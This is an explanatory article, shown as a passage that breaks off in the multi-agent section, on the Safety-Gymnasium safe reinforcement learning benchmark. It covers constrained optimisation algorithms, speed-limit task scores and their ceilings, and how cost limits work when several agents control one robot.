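# Multi-agent, vision-based and speed-limit tasks in Safety-Gymnasium

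## What is Safety-Gymnasium, and how does it score safety?

Safety-Gymnasium is a collection of simulated robot tasks for research on safe reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some measure of harm below a set level. A group at Peking University released the collection in 2023. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Safety-Gymnasium*, together with SafePO, a library of 16 learning algorithms, and report results on 54 tasks. Much of the design comes from Safety Gym, a smaller suite that OpenAI published in 2019. The newer collection adds tasks with speed limits, tasks that several agents control jointly, and tasks in which the agent sees only camera images.

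### One step of a task

SafetyPointGoal1 is one of the simpler tasks. Point, a small robot that can turn and drive forwards or backwards, has to reach a green circle on a flat floor. Scattered around the floor are hazards, circular patches that the robot can drive through but is supposed to avoid. At each time step the agent sends two numbers, one for turning and one for driving, and the simulator returns an observation, a reward and a cost. The observation is a list of sensor readings, such as the robot's acceleration and velocity, and lidar readings of the objects around it. The reward is positive when the robot has moved closer to the goal, with a bonus for reaching it, after which the goal moves to a new place. The cost is 1 if the robot is inside a hazard and 0 otherwise.

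Safety-Gymnasium's step function returns six outputs, including a separate one for cost, as the README in Ecosyste.ms' *safety-gymnasium* explains. The step function in Gymnasium, the general-purpose library on which the collection builds, returns only five, so a cost would have to go inside a dictionary of diagnostics.

Suppose a hazard lies on the straight line between the robot and the goal. Driving across it for ten steps earns the reward soonest but adds a cost of 10. Driving round it adds no cost but takes longer, so the robot reaches fewer goals in a fixed-length episode. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2019 paper on Safety Gym by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, set the episode length at 1,000 steps and allowed an average total cost of 25 per episode. Since each step has a cost of 0 or 1, that limit amounts to an average of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000.

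### The constrained problem

The formal name for such a task is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each transition. The constrained version adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit b. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions: for every state it gives the probability of each action. Write J^R(π) for the total reward that π can expect to collect and J^C(π) for the total cost it can expect to incur. With a single cost, the problem is to find the policy that will

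maximise J^R(π) subject to J^C(π) ≤ b.

When a task has several costs, the policy has to keep every cost within its limit at once. Ray and colleagues instead combined all of a task's safety rules into one cost with one limit.

The limit applies to the average cost per episode, so an agent that has no violations in nine episodes and incurs a cost of 250 in the tenth exactly meets a limit of 25. Ray and colleagues mention stricter forms, such as a ceiling on the probability of a bad episode or a separate constraint for every state, but both they and Ji and colleagues used the average in their experiments. The published scores are undiscounted totals over an episode, although Ji and colleagues define total reward and total cost with a discount factor, which makes later steps count for less. They train with a factor of 0.99. Since each step's cost is 0 or 1, a discounted total could not exceed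 100, yet their results include costs above 900.

Limiting the cost is more complicated than subtracting it from the reward at a fixed rate, but it lets the designer specify the desired level of safety directly. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the earlier suite, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. If the designer fixes the acceptable collision rate instead, the training procedure can raise the fine until the car meets that rate. Ray and colleagues note that no formula turns a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training starts. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too large a one can leave the agent unable to learn the task at all. They add that once the cost is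 below the limit, further caution makes the system no safer in any useful sense.

One criticism is that somebody still has to write the cost function, and can get it wrong just as people get reward functions wrong. Ray and colleagues discuss this problem and answer, partly by conjecture, that a rule such as "do not strike a person" should carry over from one job to another more easily than a description of the job does. Safety-Gymnasium's scores don't help settle this dispute, because every task comes with its cost function already written.

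### How the algorithms learn

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used algorithm that ignores cost. It runs the current policy for a batch of steps, 20,000 in Ji and colleagues' settings. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward each state should lead to, and the gap between what followed an action and what the critic expected is that action's advantage, A. PPO then changes the policy so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less so. To keep one batch from moving the policy too far, it compares the new probability of each action with the old one. If ρ is the ratio of the two, PPO maximises the average of

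min( ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A ),

where "clip" holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. Once an action's probability has shifted by a fifth in the favourable direction, a further shift earns nothing, and after several passes over the data PPO collects a new batch. Since cost appears nowhere in this procedure, PPO shows how much a task pays to an agent that breaks the rules freely.

A Lagrangian method puts the adjustable fine into practice. It replaces the reward objective with

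L(π, λ) = J^R(π) − λ · (J^C(π) − b),

where λ, the multiplier, is the price of a unit of cost and never falls below zero. The policy changes so as to raise L. The multiplier changes in the opposite interest, rising while average cost exceeds b and falling while it is below. PPO-Lag is PPO with this addition, and TRPO-Lag does the same for TRPO, an older relative of PPO. The weakness is delay. As long as cost remains over the limit λ keeps growing, so when cost finally drops the price is too high; the agent becomes timid, λ sinks, and violations return. Ji and colleagues observed these swings, and found them more conspicuous in PPO-Lag than in its main rival, CPO. They also found that CPPO-PID, a variant that sets λ with the kind of feedback controller that engineers use in thermostats, spent less of its training far above the limit. The settings matter a good deal: if λ responds too fast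 the swings get worse, and if it responds too slowly training drags.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is the standard trust-region method for these problems. It does not carry a multiplier λ over from one batch to the next. Each update considers only policies within a trust region, meaning those whose action probabilities differ from the current policy's by less than a small threshold. Within this region, CPO treats expected return and expected cost as linear functions of the network's parameters and solves for the step that raises return most while keeping the predicted cost within the limit b. If the current policy is so far over the limit that no such step exists, CPO takes a step that lowers cost. In theory, every update then leaves the agent at or near the limit. In practice, the linear estimates are somewhat wrong each time, and CPO has no equivalent of a rising λ to correct for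 accumulated error.

Ray and colleagues expected CPO to do well, but it did poorly. They averaged results over their 18 constrained tasks and scaled them so that PPO scored 1 for both return and excess cost, the amount by which cost exceeded the limit. PPO-Lag scored 0.24 for return and 0.026 for excess cost. CPO scored 0.784 and 0.593, keeping most of PPO's return by continuing to exceed the limit.

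### From Safety Gym to Safety-Gymnasium

Safety Gym had three robots: Point, a wheeled Car and a four-legged Doggo. Its three tasks were Goal, Button (press the lit button and no other) and Push (move a box to a target). Each combination of robot and task had a hazard-free version for debugging and two versions with different levels of clutter. The layout changed at random in every episode so an agent could not memorise a route. Agents could use camera input, but it was crude because the scenes consisted of basic geometric shapes.

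The software aged badly. Safety Gym depended on mujoco-py, a Python interface to the physics simulator MuJoCo, and work on mujoco-py stopped after 2021. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the suite on MuJoCo itself, which they say doubled the speed of rendering on an ordinary processor. They added two robots, a racing car and an ant, and retuned Point and Car, which had tended to oscillate. They also added whole families of tasks:

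- Safe Velocity, in which six simulated bodies earn reward for moving forwards and incur a cost when they exceed a speed limit. Researchers were already using such tasks without any official version of them.
- Safe Vision, in which camera images replace the list of sensor readings.
- Safe Multi-Agent, in which several agents control parts of one robot, or several robots share a floor.

Another group of tasks runs on Isaac Gym, a simulator that uses graphics processors, and has robotic hands throw and catch a ball. Ji and colleagues' main comparison covered 54 tasks: 40 navigation tasks, six speed-limit tasks for single agents and eight for teams. It included no vision-based tasks.

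All of this came out within about seven months. The repository dates from 27 January 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Safety-Gymnasium*. An early version, 0.1.2, offered only navigation and speed-limit tasks, and its page in the public index of Python packages, PyPI's *Safety-Gymnasium*, lists vision under "future plans". Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium* covers the later changes. Version 0.2.0 revised the speed-limit tasks, which is why their names end in "v1". Version 1.0.0 added the camera and multi-agent tasks, 1.1.0 added a set of Formula One circuits, and 1.2.0 added tasks in which separate robots interact. Safety CLI's *Safety-gymnasium* dates version 1.2.1 to 24 August 2023 and lists nothing later.

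By 2026 the project was still available but close to dormant. In July 2026 PKU-Alignment, the Peking University team that developed it, still had the repository pinned to its GitHub page, with 571 stars, though the team now describes its work as aligning large language models. As of May 2025, the last change Ecosyste.ms had recorded was from February of that year. For the companion library, SafePO, Ecosyste.ms' *Safe Policy Optimization* listed no changes after March 2024. Ecosyste.ms still found nine new issues and five proposed code changes in the twelve months before its latest count, and the maintainers accepted two of the changes.

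Running the tasks today requires an old software environment. The README rules out Python 3.11, and the package requires a version of Gymnasium from before 1.0, although Gymnasium had reached 1.3.0 in April 2026, according to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*. The lack of updates has also kept the tasks unchanged, which helps people compare results.

### Reading a score

Ji and colleagues train each algorithm with a cost limit of 25, then run the finished policy ten times, over several random seeds, and average the results. They report both raw and normalised return and cost. Normalised return is the algorithm's return divided by PPO's return on the same task, or by that of MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO, for teams of agents. Normalised cost is the algorithm's cost divided by 25, so a value above 1.00 means the algorithm exceeded the limit.

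This is part of their row for the Point robot's Goal task at level 1. PCPO is a variant of CPO that first improves return, then projects the policy back towards the limit.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost | Normalised return | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 26.32 | 48.20 | 1.00 | 1.93 |
| PPO-Lag | 12.46 | 37.62 | 0.47 | 1.50 |
| CPO | 20.52 | 27.44 | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| TRPO-Lag | 18.99 | 22.87 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
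| PCPO | 18.79 | 20.48 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

TRPO-Lag's figures are 18.99 ÷ 26.32 = 0.72 and 22.87 ÷ 25 = 0.91. Ray and colleagues rank any agent over the limit below every agent within it, whatever their returns. By that rule PPO, PPO-Lag and CPO all fail, though CPO's excess of 2.44 could be chance, since the published averages have no measure of spread. TRPO-Lag then ranks above PCPO because its return is higher, and PCPO's lower cost does not count. PPO-Lag does worst of the algorithms designed to stay within the limit. It earns less than half of PPO's return and still clearly exceeds the limit, so the advantage that Lagrangian methods had over CPO in 2019 does not hold on every task or in every implementation.

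A normalised return of 1.00 is only a reference point, because PPO sometimes learns a task badly. On Push at level 1 with the Point robot, PPO's return was only 0.82. RCPO, a Lagrangian method, reached 4.35 within the limit, which is a normalised return of 5.30.

Both numbers describe the finished policy. Ray and colleagues had recommended a third, the average cost per step over the whole of training, arguing that a robot learning in the real world does its damage while it learns. Ji and colleagues leave it out of their results tables. Benchmark papers usually compare only final return and final cost, according to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024).

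Researchers call a benchmark task saturated when it no longer separates good methods from better ones. A constrained task should count as saturated only when leading methods stay within the cost limit and their return is close to the best that any policy could achieve under that limit. Low cost alone is not enough, since a robot that stands still never enters a hazard. On the Doggo robot's Goal task at level 2, for example, all eight cost-aware algorithms stayed far below the limit, seven of them with a cost of exactly zero, but none had a return above 0.28. PPO had a return of 42.04 on the same task by moving through the hazards.

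The return half of the test is harder to apply because no results table lists the best possible return under the cost limit. PPO's return is not a substitute, since part of it comes from violations. On the Goal task in the table above, TRPO-Lag meets the cost limit with 72% of PPO's return, but the table doesn't show whether the missing 28% is an unavoidable result of driving around hazards or a failure to learn. Judging a task saturated therefore requires a separate estimate of the best possible return, either calculated from the task's reward formula or inferred when stronger algorithms repeatedly fail to beat the same score.

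## How do the speed-limit tasks work, and are they already solved?

In each of the six Safe Velocity tasks, a simulated body earns reward for moving forwards, and its only safety rule is a speed limit. There are no goals, hazards or obstacles, and the body starts every episode in almost the same pose. The bodies come from ordinary locomotion benchmarks in Gymnasium, which have no speed limit. Ant has four legs and eight motors. HalfCheetah runs on two legs, Walker2d walks on two and Hopper hops on one. These three move in a vertical plane, so they cannot drift sideways. Humanoid is a two-legged figure with arms, and Swimmer is a chain of three links that wriggles through a fluid.

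On five of the six speed-limit tasks, all but Swimmer, the best algorithms stay within the cost limit and come close to the highest return that the speed limit allows.

### The cost rule and the six limits

At every step the simulator compares the body's speed v with a fixed threshold:

cost = 1 if v > v_limit, otherwise 0.

For the three bodies that move in a vertical plane, v is |v_x|, the speed along the track. Ant and Humanoid can also move sideways, so for them v = √(v_x² + v_y²). An Ant that runs forwards at 2.5 metres per second while sliding sideways at 1.0 has a speed of 2.69, which is over its limit of 2.6222 even though its forward speed alone is not. Swimmer also moves in two dimensions, but only v_x counts. The *Safe Velocity* page of Safety-Gymnasium's documentation explains that Swimmer has to oscillate from side to side to make any progress.

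The same page lists the current limits (v1) and the ones they replaced (v0), here in metres per second:

| Robot | Limit in v1 | Limit in v0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2.6222 | 2.5745 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.2096 | 2.8795 |
| Hopper | 0.7402 | 0.37315 |
| Humanoid | 1.4149 | 2.3475 |
| Swimmer | 0.2282 | 0.04845 |
| Walker2d | 2.3415 | 1.7075 |

The revision doubled Hopper's limit, raised Swimmer's almost fivefold and cut Humanoid's by 40%, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

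The developers set each limit at half the top speed that PPO reached after one million training steps, though another edition of Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* gives ten million. One million looks more likely, because HalfCheetah's limit implies a top speed of 6.4 metres per second, whereas the PPO agent in Ji and colleagues' results averaged at least 7.0.

Each step over the speed limit adds a cost of 1, whether the body is moving at 3.3 metres per second or 7. With a cost limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a body may therefore exceed its speed limit on 2.5% of steps. PPO on HalfCheetah exceeds it on about 933 steps, or 93%.

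### An earlier version with a different cost

*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) introduced one of the unofficial speed-limit tasks that preceded Safety-Gymnasium. It used the same six bodies to test a new algorithm, FOCOPS, which first finds the ideal next policy close to the current one, whether or not the neural network can represent it, and then trains the network towards that policy. The standard limit was already set at half of PPO's speed, but each step's cost was the speed itself, and the limit applied to the total cost over an episode.

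That rule caps average speed, so an agent could sprint for part of the episode and then rest without exceeding the cap. Under Safety-Gymnasium's rule, sprinting for half of an episode incurs a cost of 500, twenty times the cost limit.

Algorithms performed very differently on the 2020 tasks. Zhang and colleagues report average returns on Hopper from 750 for TRPO-Lag to 1,953 for FOCOPS. On Humanoid, PPO-Lag had a return of 471, compared with 4,530 for FOCOPS. TRPO-Lag also exceeded the HalfCheetah limit by nearly 9%. They then tested FOCOPS with the limit set at 25%, 50% and 75% of PPO's cost and found that it could keep to all three. They ran no other method in that test, so it does not show whether a lower speed limit would widen the gaps between methods.

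### The launch results

Ji and colleagues trained eight cost-aware algorithms on each of the six bodies. Averaged over the six, PPO-Lag's cost was 98% lower than PPO's and its return was 45% lower. They state that every cost-aware algorithm kept its average cost within the limit on these tasks, and that differences in return between algorithms were negligible.

Four of the 48 entries in the paper's own table contradict the first statement because their costs exceed the limit. On Swimmer, PPO-Lag had a cost of 27.68 and FOCOPS had 32.62. On HalfCheetah, TRPO-Lag had 25.23, an excess too small to mean much. On Humanoid, TRPO-Lag had 59.85, more than double the limit.

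A single bad run may explain the Humanoid figure. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a results page for a second library by the same group, gives TRPO-Lag a cost of 59.56 on Humanoid with a standard deviation of 117.37. The benchmark script on that page uses five random seeds. Four runs with a cost near 1 and a fifth near 294 would produce this average and spread. If so, TRPO-Lag usually learns to obey the limit on Humanoid but occasionally fails badly.

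The FOCOPS violation on Swimmer may come from the reimplementation. When Ji and colleagues ran the original FOCOPS code, Swimmer's cost was 0.71 of the limit and the return was 0.68 of PPO's. With their own version, the cost was 1.30 times the limit and the return was 0.47 of PPO's. The gap between implementations is larger on Humanoid, where CPO reached 0.71 of PPO's return in the group's SafePO library but only 0.05 in OpenAI's older code. Within SafePO, all eight algorithms fell between 0.64 and 0.73.

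The second statement, about negligible differences, holds for some bodies. On Ant, seven of the eight algorithms had returns between 3,071 and 3,297, while PCPO had 2,276. But on Walker2d, returns ranged from 1,698 for PCPO to 3,210 for TRPO-Lag, and on Swimmer they ranged from 56 for FOCOPS to 109 for CPPO-PID.

On Walker2d, the remaining problem appears to be reliability. In the OmniSafe results, TRPO-Lag averages a return of 3,207 with a standard deviation of 8, while CPPO-PID averages 2,183 with a standard deviation of 1,301. This spread suggests that some CPPO-PID runs learn a fast gait that obeys the speed limit and others never do.

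### How much return the speed limit allows

On these tasks the reward formula gives a rough ceiling on the return that a policy within the speed limit can earn. At each step Gymnasium's HalfCheetah earns its forward velocity in metres per second, minus a charge for motor effort. The charge is 0.1 times the sum of the squares of six motor commands, each between −1 and 1. A policy that never breaks the speed limit therefore cannot earn more per episode than

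1,000 × 3.2096 ≈ 3,210.

Motor effort lowers this ceiling by up to 600. The 25 permitted violations raise it by roughly 95, or 25 × (7.0 − 3.2), at PPO's speed of about 7 metres per second.

PPO-Lag's published return on HalfCheetah is 3,025 with a safety cost of zero, or 94% of the ceiling. The remaining 185 points equal 0.185 per step. The penalty for running the motors at a little over half strength would account for that gap, so there may be almost nothing left to gain.

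CPPO-PID's published return of 3,337 is impossible under the documented rules, which cap the return at 3,210 for an agent that stays within the speed limit. Its cost of 1.09 means that it broke the limit on about one step per episode, and one step cannot add the other 127 points. The change of version does not explain the figure either, because the older speed limit was lower and would cap the return at 2,880. In the OmniSafe results, CPPO-PID has a return of 2,838, and all 16 cost-aware algorithms stay below 3,210 on this body. A speed limit of 3.5, half of the fully trained PPO's average speed of 7.0, would make 3,337 possible, but the documentation lists no such limit. The figure should not count as the score to beat until someone reproduces it.

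The same calculation works for the other bodies once it includes Gymnasium's bonus for staying upright. The bonus per step is 1 for Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, 5 for Humanoid and 0 for Swimmer. Humanoid's forward velocity is also multiplied by 1.25 in the reward. The table compares the resulting ceilings with the best return of any algorithm within the cost limit, first in Ji and colleagues' launch results and then in OmniSafe's. It omits the impossible HalfCheetah figure. The ceilings don't account for motor effort or the 25 permitted violations.

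| Robot | Ceiling | Best at launch | Best in later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,740 | 1,716 (99%) | 1,716 (99%) |
| Humanoid | 6,769 | 6,621 (98%) | 6,624 (98%) |
| Walker2d | 3,342 | 3,210 (96%) | 3,207 (96%) |
| HalfCheetah | 3,210 | 3,025 (94%) | 2,965 (92%) |
| Ant | 3,622 | 3,297 (91%) | 3,262 (90%) |
| Swimmer | 228 | 109 (48%) | 91 (40%) |

The last column is weak confirmation because the same group produced both sets of results, and several entries are so close that both sets may come from the same trained policies.

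Hopper and Walker2d are saturated by any reasonable standard. Humanoid's percentage is inflated, because a robot that stood still for the whole episode would collect 5,000 points. Even without those points, the best policy earned a high share of the maximum reward for moving forwards, at 92%. Ant looks furthest from its ceiling among the five, but it has the largest penalty for effort, up to 4 points per step. The penalty for commands at less than a third of full strength would account for the whole gap.

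The ceilings help explain the 45% loss of return. Excluding Swimmer, a policy that always obeyed the speed limit could reach at most about 62% of PPO's return on average, and PPO-Lag reached about 54%. Most of its loss therefore came from the limit itself, which the designers set at half of PPO's speed.

Swimmer's ceiling is less informative because the body moves in pulses. Its speed has to stay under the limit at the peak of each stroke, so its average must be lower than the limit. Even so, poor learning probably explains much of the shortfall. OmniSafe compared three libraries' versions of PPO on Swimmer with no constraint. Its own version had a return of 113, while those from two general-purpose libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3, had returns of 38 and 274. Swimmer can evidently move much faster than it does with the safety libraries' PPO, and a slowed-down version of that faster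 stroke might earn well over CPPO-PID's 109 within the limit. CPPO-PID's normalised score, 0.91 of PPO's return, looks nearly perfect only because PPO itself did badly.

### Why navigation tasks are harder

The same algorithms exceed the same cost limit much more often on the navigation tasks. In Ji and colleagues' results, 87 of the 160 average costs on the 20 level-1 navigation tasks are over the limit, compared with four of 48 on the speed-limit tasks. Returns also vary more between algorithms. On the Car robot's Goal task, they range from 1.0 for CPPO-PID to 27.5 for TRPO-Lag.

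Individual runs also vary far more on the Point robot's Goal task than on HalfCheetah. In the OmniSafe results, PPO-Lag has an average cost of 25.80 on the Goal task, almost exactly at the limit, with a standard deviation of 34.99. On HalfCheetah, its cost is 3.44 with a standard deviation of 4.77.

Ji and colleagues attribute the contrast to randomness. Most navigation tasks rearrange their obstacles in every episode, whereas HalfCheetah episodes are nearly identical. In those navigation tasks, a policy's cost therefore fluctuates from one batch of training data to the next, and an algorithm that adjusts the policy's caution based on the latest batch fluctuates too.

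Randomness is probably only part of the explanation. In the Circle tasks, a robot earns reward for moving round a circle and incurs a cost whenever it is beyond a boundary on either side. These navigation tasks have a fixed layout, yet 32 of their 40 average costs at level 1 are over the limit, a larger share than on the other navigation tasks.

Speed limits may also be easier to obey. A running robot's observation includes its own velocity, and it can always stop the cost by slowing down. A robot among hazards has to infer their positions from lidar and choose a route early enough to avoid them, and a robot outside a Circle boundary keeps incurring cost until it drives back.

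### Newer methods and stricter limits

Final returns are now close to the ceiling on most of these bodies, so the remaining difference between methods is how often they break the limit while learning. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) introduces C-TRPO, an algorithm designed to reduce those violations. It modifies CPO, which accounts for the cost limit only when an update is about to cross it, so small errors in the cost estimate can push the policy over the limit.

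C-TRPO changes how the algorithm measures the size of an update. It adds a second term to the usual difference in action probabilities. This term rises more and more steeply as the predicted cost approaches the limit, and counts as infinite beyond it. Each update has a fixed maximum size, which steps towards the limit reach quickly, so the policy tends to move along the boundary instead of into it. If the cost exceeds the limit anyway, C-TRPO ignores reward and lowers cost until it is below 80% of the limit.

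Milosevic and colleagues compared it with nine other algorithms on four speed-limit and four navigation tasks, training each for ten million steps with five seeds. To measure violations during training they used cost regret,

Σ_k max(0, J^C(π_k) − b),

which adds up, over all the policies π_k that training passes through, the amount by which expected cost exceeded the limit b. C-TRPO's final return was comparable with the leaders', and its final cost was within the limit, while CPO and CUP, a method that projects each update back towards safe policies, ended above it. TRPO-Lag also finished within the limit, but with much more regret. P3O, which subtracts a penalty with a fixed weight, had the least regret of all and paid for it in return.

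These comparisons pool all eight tasks, so they do not show how much of C-TRPO's advantage comes from the four speed-limit tasks. A separate test on Ant suggests that an easy task can still be informative about training. Adding random noise to the algorithm's cost estimates lowered the final return only slightly, but regret rose with the amount of noise. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on a newer method, describes C-TRPO's updates near the limit as conservative but stable.

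Another way to make the tasks harder is to permit no violations. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the cost limit to 0 for ten existing algorithms, including C-TRPO, and tests them on navigation tasks and on Hopper and Swimmer. The aim is a policy that almost never takes an unsafe step.

On Hopper this should hardly change the best possible return, because twenty-five steps at PPO's speed are worth only about 16 points out of 1,740. The OmniSafe results already include policies with almost no violations, trained by a method that ends an episode early once its cost reaches 25. TRPO trained this way had a return of 1,646 on Hopper at a cost of 0.42, 6,332 on Humanoid at a cost of zero, and 3,053 on Ant at a cost of 0.40, each within 7% of the best return for its task in the same results. On Swimmer its return was only 39, at a cost of 23.

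A limit of zero is still much harder for the algorithms. Since cost cannot fall below zero, a Lagrangian method's penalty weight can only stay the same or rise. C-TRPO needs some distance between the current cost and the limit to shape its updates, and a limit of zero leaves none. Near-perfect policies for Hopper already exist, so if these methods do badly on it under a zero limit, it is more likely because their designers assumed a positive limit than because the task is too hard.

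## How is one robot turned into a team of agents, and who bears the cost?

In the multi-agent velocity tasks, several agents share one of the six bodies from the single-agent speed-limit tasks, and each agent controls only some of the motors. The reward and the type of cost stay the same. For example, if one agent controls an Ant's front legs and another controls its back legs, the Ant can run well only if the two agents learn to work together.

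The idea of splitting one robot among several agents comes from Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a set of tasks that Schroeder de Witt, Peng and colleagues published in 2020 to study cooperation. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) mentions one practical motive for splitting a robot that a single controller can already run, which is that engineers can quickly assemble modular robots for different jobs. The split also helps researchers, because results for a single controller on the same body give a rough standard for judging the team.

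### Three ways to divide the Ant

Each of the Ant's four legs has a hip joint and an ankle joint, with a motor at each. At every step a controller chooses eight torques, one per joint, each between −1 and 1. A partition assigns every joint to one agent. Farama Foundation's *Ant*, which documents an updated copy of Multi-Agent MuJoCo, describes three partitions:

- **2x4:** one agent controls the two front legs and the other controls the two back legs.
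- **2x4d:** one agent controls the front left and back right legs, and the other controls the remaining diagonal pair.
- **4x2:** each of four agents controls one leg.

The first number in a name is the number of agents, the second is the number of joints each one controls, and the "d" stands for diagonal. At each step every agent chooses torques for its own joints, and the simulator applies all eight to the body at once. All agents receive the same reward, and the episode ends for all of them together.

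The partition determines which movements require cooperation. If the Ant trots, moving diagonally opposite legs together, each agent in 2x4d can synchronise its own pair. In 2x4, each agent controls one leg of each diagonal pair, so the two agents have to coordinate their timing. In 4x2, each agent controls only one leg, so synchronising any two legs requires cooperation.

Published descriptions of these partitions contain mistakes. According to the Farama Foundation, the 2x4d partition in the original Multi-Agent MuJoCo was not actually diagonal. The foundation corrected this in its own copy, so older results under that name used a different division of the body. Ji and colleagues describe 2x4 correctly in their text, but their table of joints lists the front legs for both agents.

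### The eight partitions with a speed limit

Multi-Agent MuJoCo can divide each body in various ways, and Safety-Gymnasium keeps that feature. The developers set speed limits for only eight "typical combinations", however, as Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Multi-Agent* explains. These are presumably the eight for which Ji and colleagues report results:

| Body | Joints with motors | Partitions |
|---|---|---|
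| Ant | 8 | 2x4 and 4x2 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 2x3 and 6x1 |
| Hopper | 3 | 3x1 |
| Humanoid | 17 | two agents, with 9 and 8 joints |
| Swimmer | 2 | 2x1 |
| Walker2d | 6 | 2x3 |

The Humanoid's seventeen joints do not divide evenly between two agents, so its partition is called 9|8. The results table prints it as "918", almost certainly because someone misread the vertical bar as a one. The diagonal Ant is not among the eight.

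The developers chose these limits through experiments, and the limits may differ from those of the single-agent tasks. If they do, comparisons between a team and a single controller are approximate.

### The constrained Markov game

A constrained Markov decision process has only one policy, so Ji and colleagues use an extension of it, the constrained Markov game, in the same form as Gu and colleagues. There are n agents. In state s, agent i draws an action aⁱ from its own policy πⁱ(aⁱ | s). The agents draw independently, so the probability of a joint action a = (a¹, …, aⁿ) is the product

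π(a | s) = π¹(a¹ | s) × … × πⁿ(aⁿ | s).

All agents then receive the same reward R(s, a), which depends on what everyone did. Agent i also incurs its own cost Cⁱ(s, aⁱ), which depends on the state and on its own action, and it has its own limit bⁱ. If Jⁱ(π) is the total cost that agent i can expect over an episode, the problem is to find the joint policy that will

maximise J^R(π) subject to Jⁱ(π) ≤ bⁱ for every agent i.

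The full definition lets each agent have several costs, but the speed-limit tasks give each agent only one. One agent's low cost cannot offset another's high cost. If one agent's limit is 25 and its expected cost is 30, the joint policy fails even if every other agent has a cost of zero.

Although the agents interact, each agent's immediate cost depends only on the current state and its own action. Gu and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that an action's immediate effects are local and that other agents suffer from it later. In their example, a car drives through a red light. Other cars may not be in danger of hitting a pedestrian at that moment, but the disrupted traffic can soon create hazards for them. In the formula, the first car's action changes the next state, which affects every agent's costs.

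### One body has only one speed

That argument suits separate vehicles better than the legs of one Ant. The Ant's cost depends on the speed of its whole body, which results from all eight torques. If the agent for the front legs chose the same torques in the same state twice, the Ant could exceed the speed limit only the second time because the back legs pushed harder. A cost that depends only on the state and the front agent's action would be the same both times.

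The same difficulty appears in a simpler game, a version of Chicken described in *Multi-Agent CMG*, part of the documentation for a different library, MASA. Two players each choose to swerve or go straight, and the cost is 1 if both go straight and 0 otherwise. In a single round, a cost that depended only on a player's own action would be wrong for going straight, because it would have to be the same whether or not the other player swerved.

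The formula is easy to repair. If the state includes the speed measured at the previous step, the cost of a violation can be counted one step late, so that it depends on the state alone. The delay changes the total cost over a 1,000-step episode by at most 1.

But this repair does not give the agents individual costs. Ji and colleagues define the velocity cost by the body's speed and give no rule for dividing it, so every agent presumably receives the same 0 or 1 at each step. Their scores are consistent with this. For the HalfCheetah with six agents, the unconstrained baseline MAPPO has a cost of 981 in an episode of 1,000 steps. If that figure were the sum of separate costs for each agent, it would be close to 5,900.

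When all agents have the same cost and the same cost limit of 25, their separate constraints amount to one. The team then has the same constrained problem as a single controller under the same speed limit, but with control divided among the agents. If every agent could see the full state, the team could reproduce any fixed rule a single controller might use, with each agent setting the actions for its own joints. Dividing control would then make a good policy harder to find without lowering the best return such a rule could achieve.

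### Which agent should slow down?

Suppose an Ant with the 2x4 partition has a speed limit of 2.6 metres per second, and each agent can either push hard or ease off. The speeds below are invented, and a real Ant's speed also depends on its momentum and the timing of its legs.

| Front legs | Back legs | Speed | Cost to each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Push | 2.8 | 1 |
| Ease off | Push | 2.6 | 0 |
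| Push | Ease off | 2.6 | 0 |
| Ease off | Ease off | 2.4 | 0 |

When both agents push, each receives a cost of 1, even though either could have prevented it alone. Working out how much each agent's action contributed to a shared result is the credit-assignment problem. The shared reward creates the same problem, but to a lesser degree. In this example, pushing adds 0.2 to the speed whatever the other agent does, but easing off removes the cost only if the other agent is pushing. Each agent's best choice therefore depends on its teammate's policy, which changes as the teammate learns.

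Ideally, one agent always eases off while the other always pushes, which gives 2.6 metres per second with no violations. Agents that learn from the same batch of experience may not find this arrangement. After a batch full of violations, both may learn to ease off, which slows the Ant to 2.4. The next batch has no violations, so both may learn to push again, and the speed returns to 2.8. A single controller would choose both actions together and could go straight to 2.6.

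Choosing at random is a poor compromise. If each agent eases off with probability p, independently of the other, both push at once on a fraction (1 − p)² of steps. To keep violations to 25 in 1,000 steps, p must be at least 0.84. Both agents then ease off together on about 71% of steps, and the average speed is 2.46, about 5% below that of the ideal arrangement. The agents can avoid this loss by settling into different roles, or by taking turns based on something both can observe, such as the body's position in its stride.

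A team can also go over the limit because several agents use up the same remaining allowance. MACPO, a trust-region method from Gu and colleagues, updates agents one after another. Each agent's reward estimate accounts for the changes that earlier agents have just made, but its cost estimate is based on its teammates' old policies. If the shared cost is 15 and the limit is 25, two agents could each accept a change that adds 10, bringing the team's cost to about 35. The theoretical version of the algorithm reserves a safety margin for the combined size of all the agents' changes. The practical version drops that margin and relies on keeping each agent's change small.

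### What each agent sees

In the constrained Markov game, every policy receives the full state, but in Multi-Agent MuJoCo an agent may observe only its own parts of the body and, depending on a depth setting, neighbouring parts. In the Farama Foundation's copy, every agent also observes the position and velocity of the Ant's torso.

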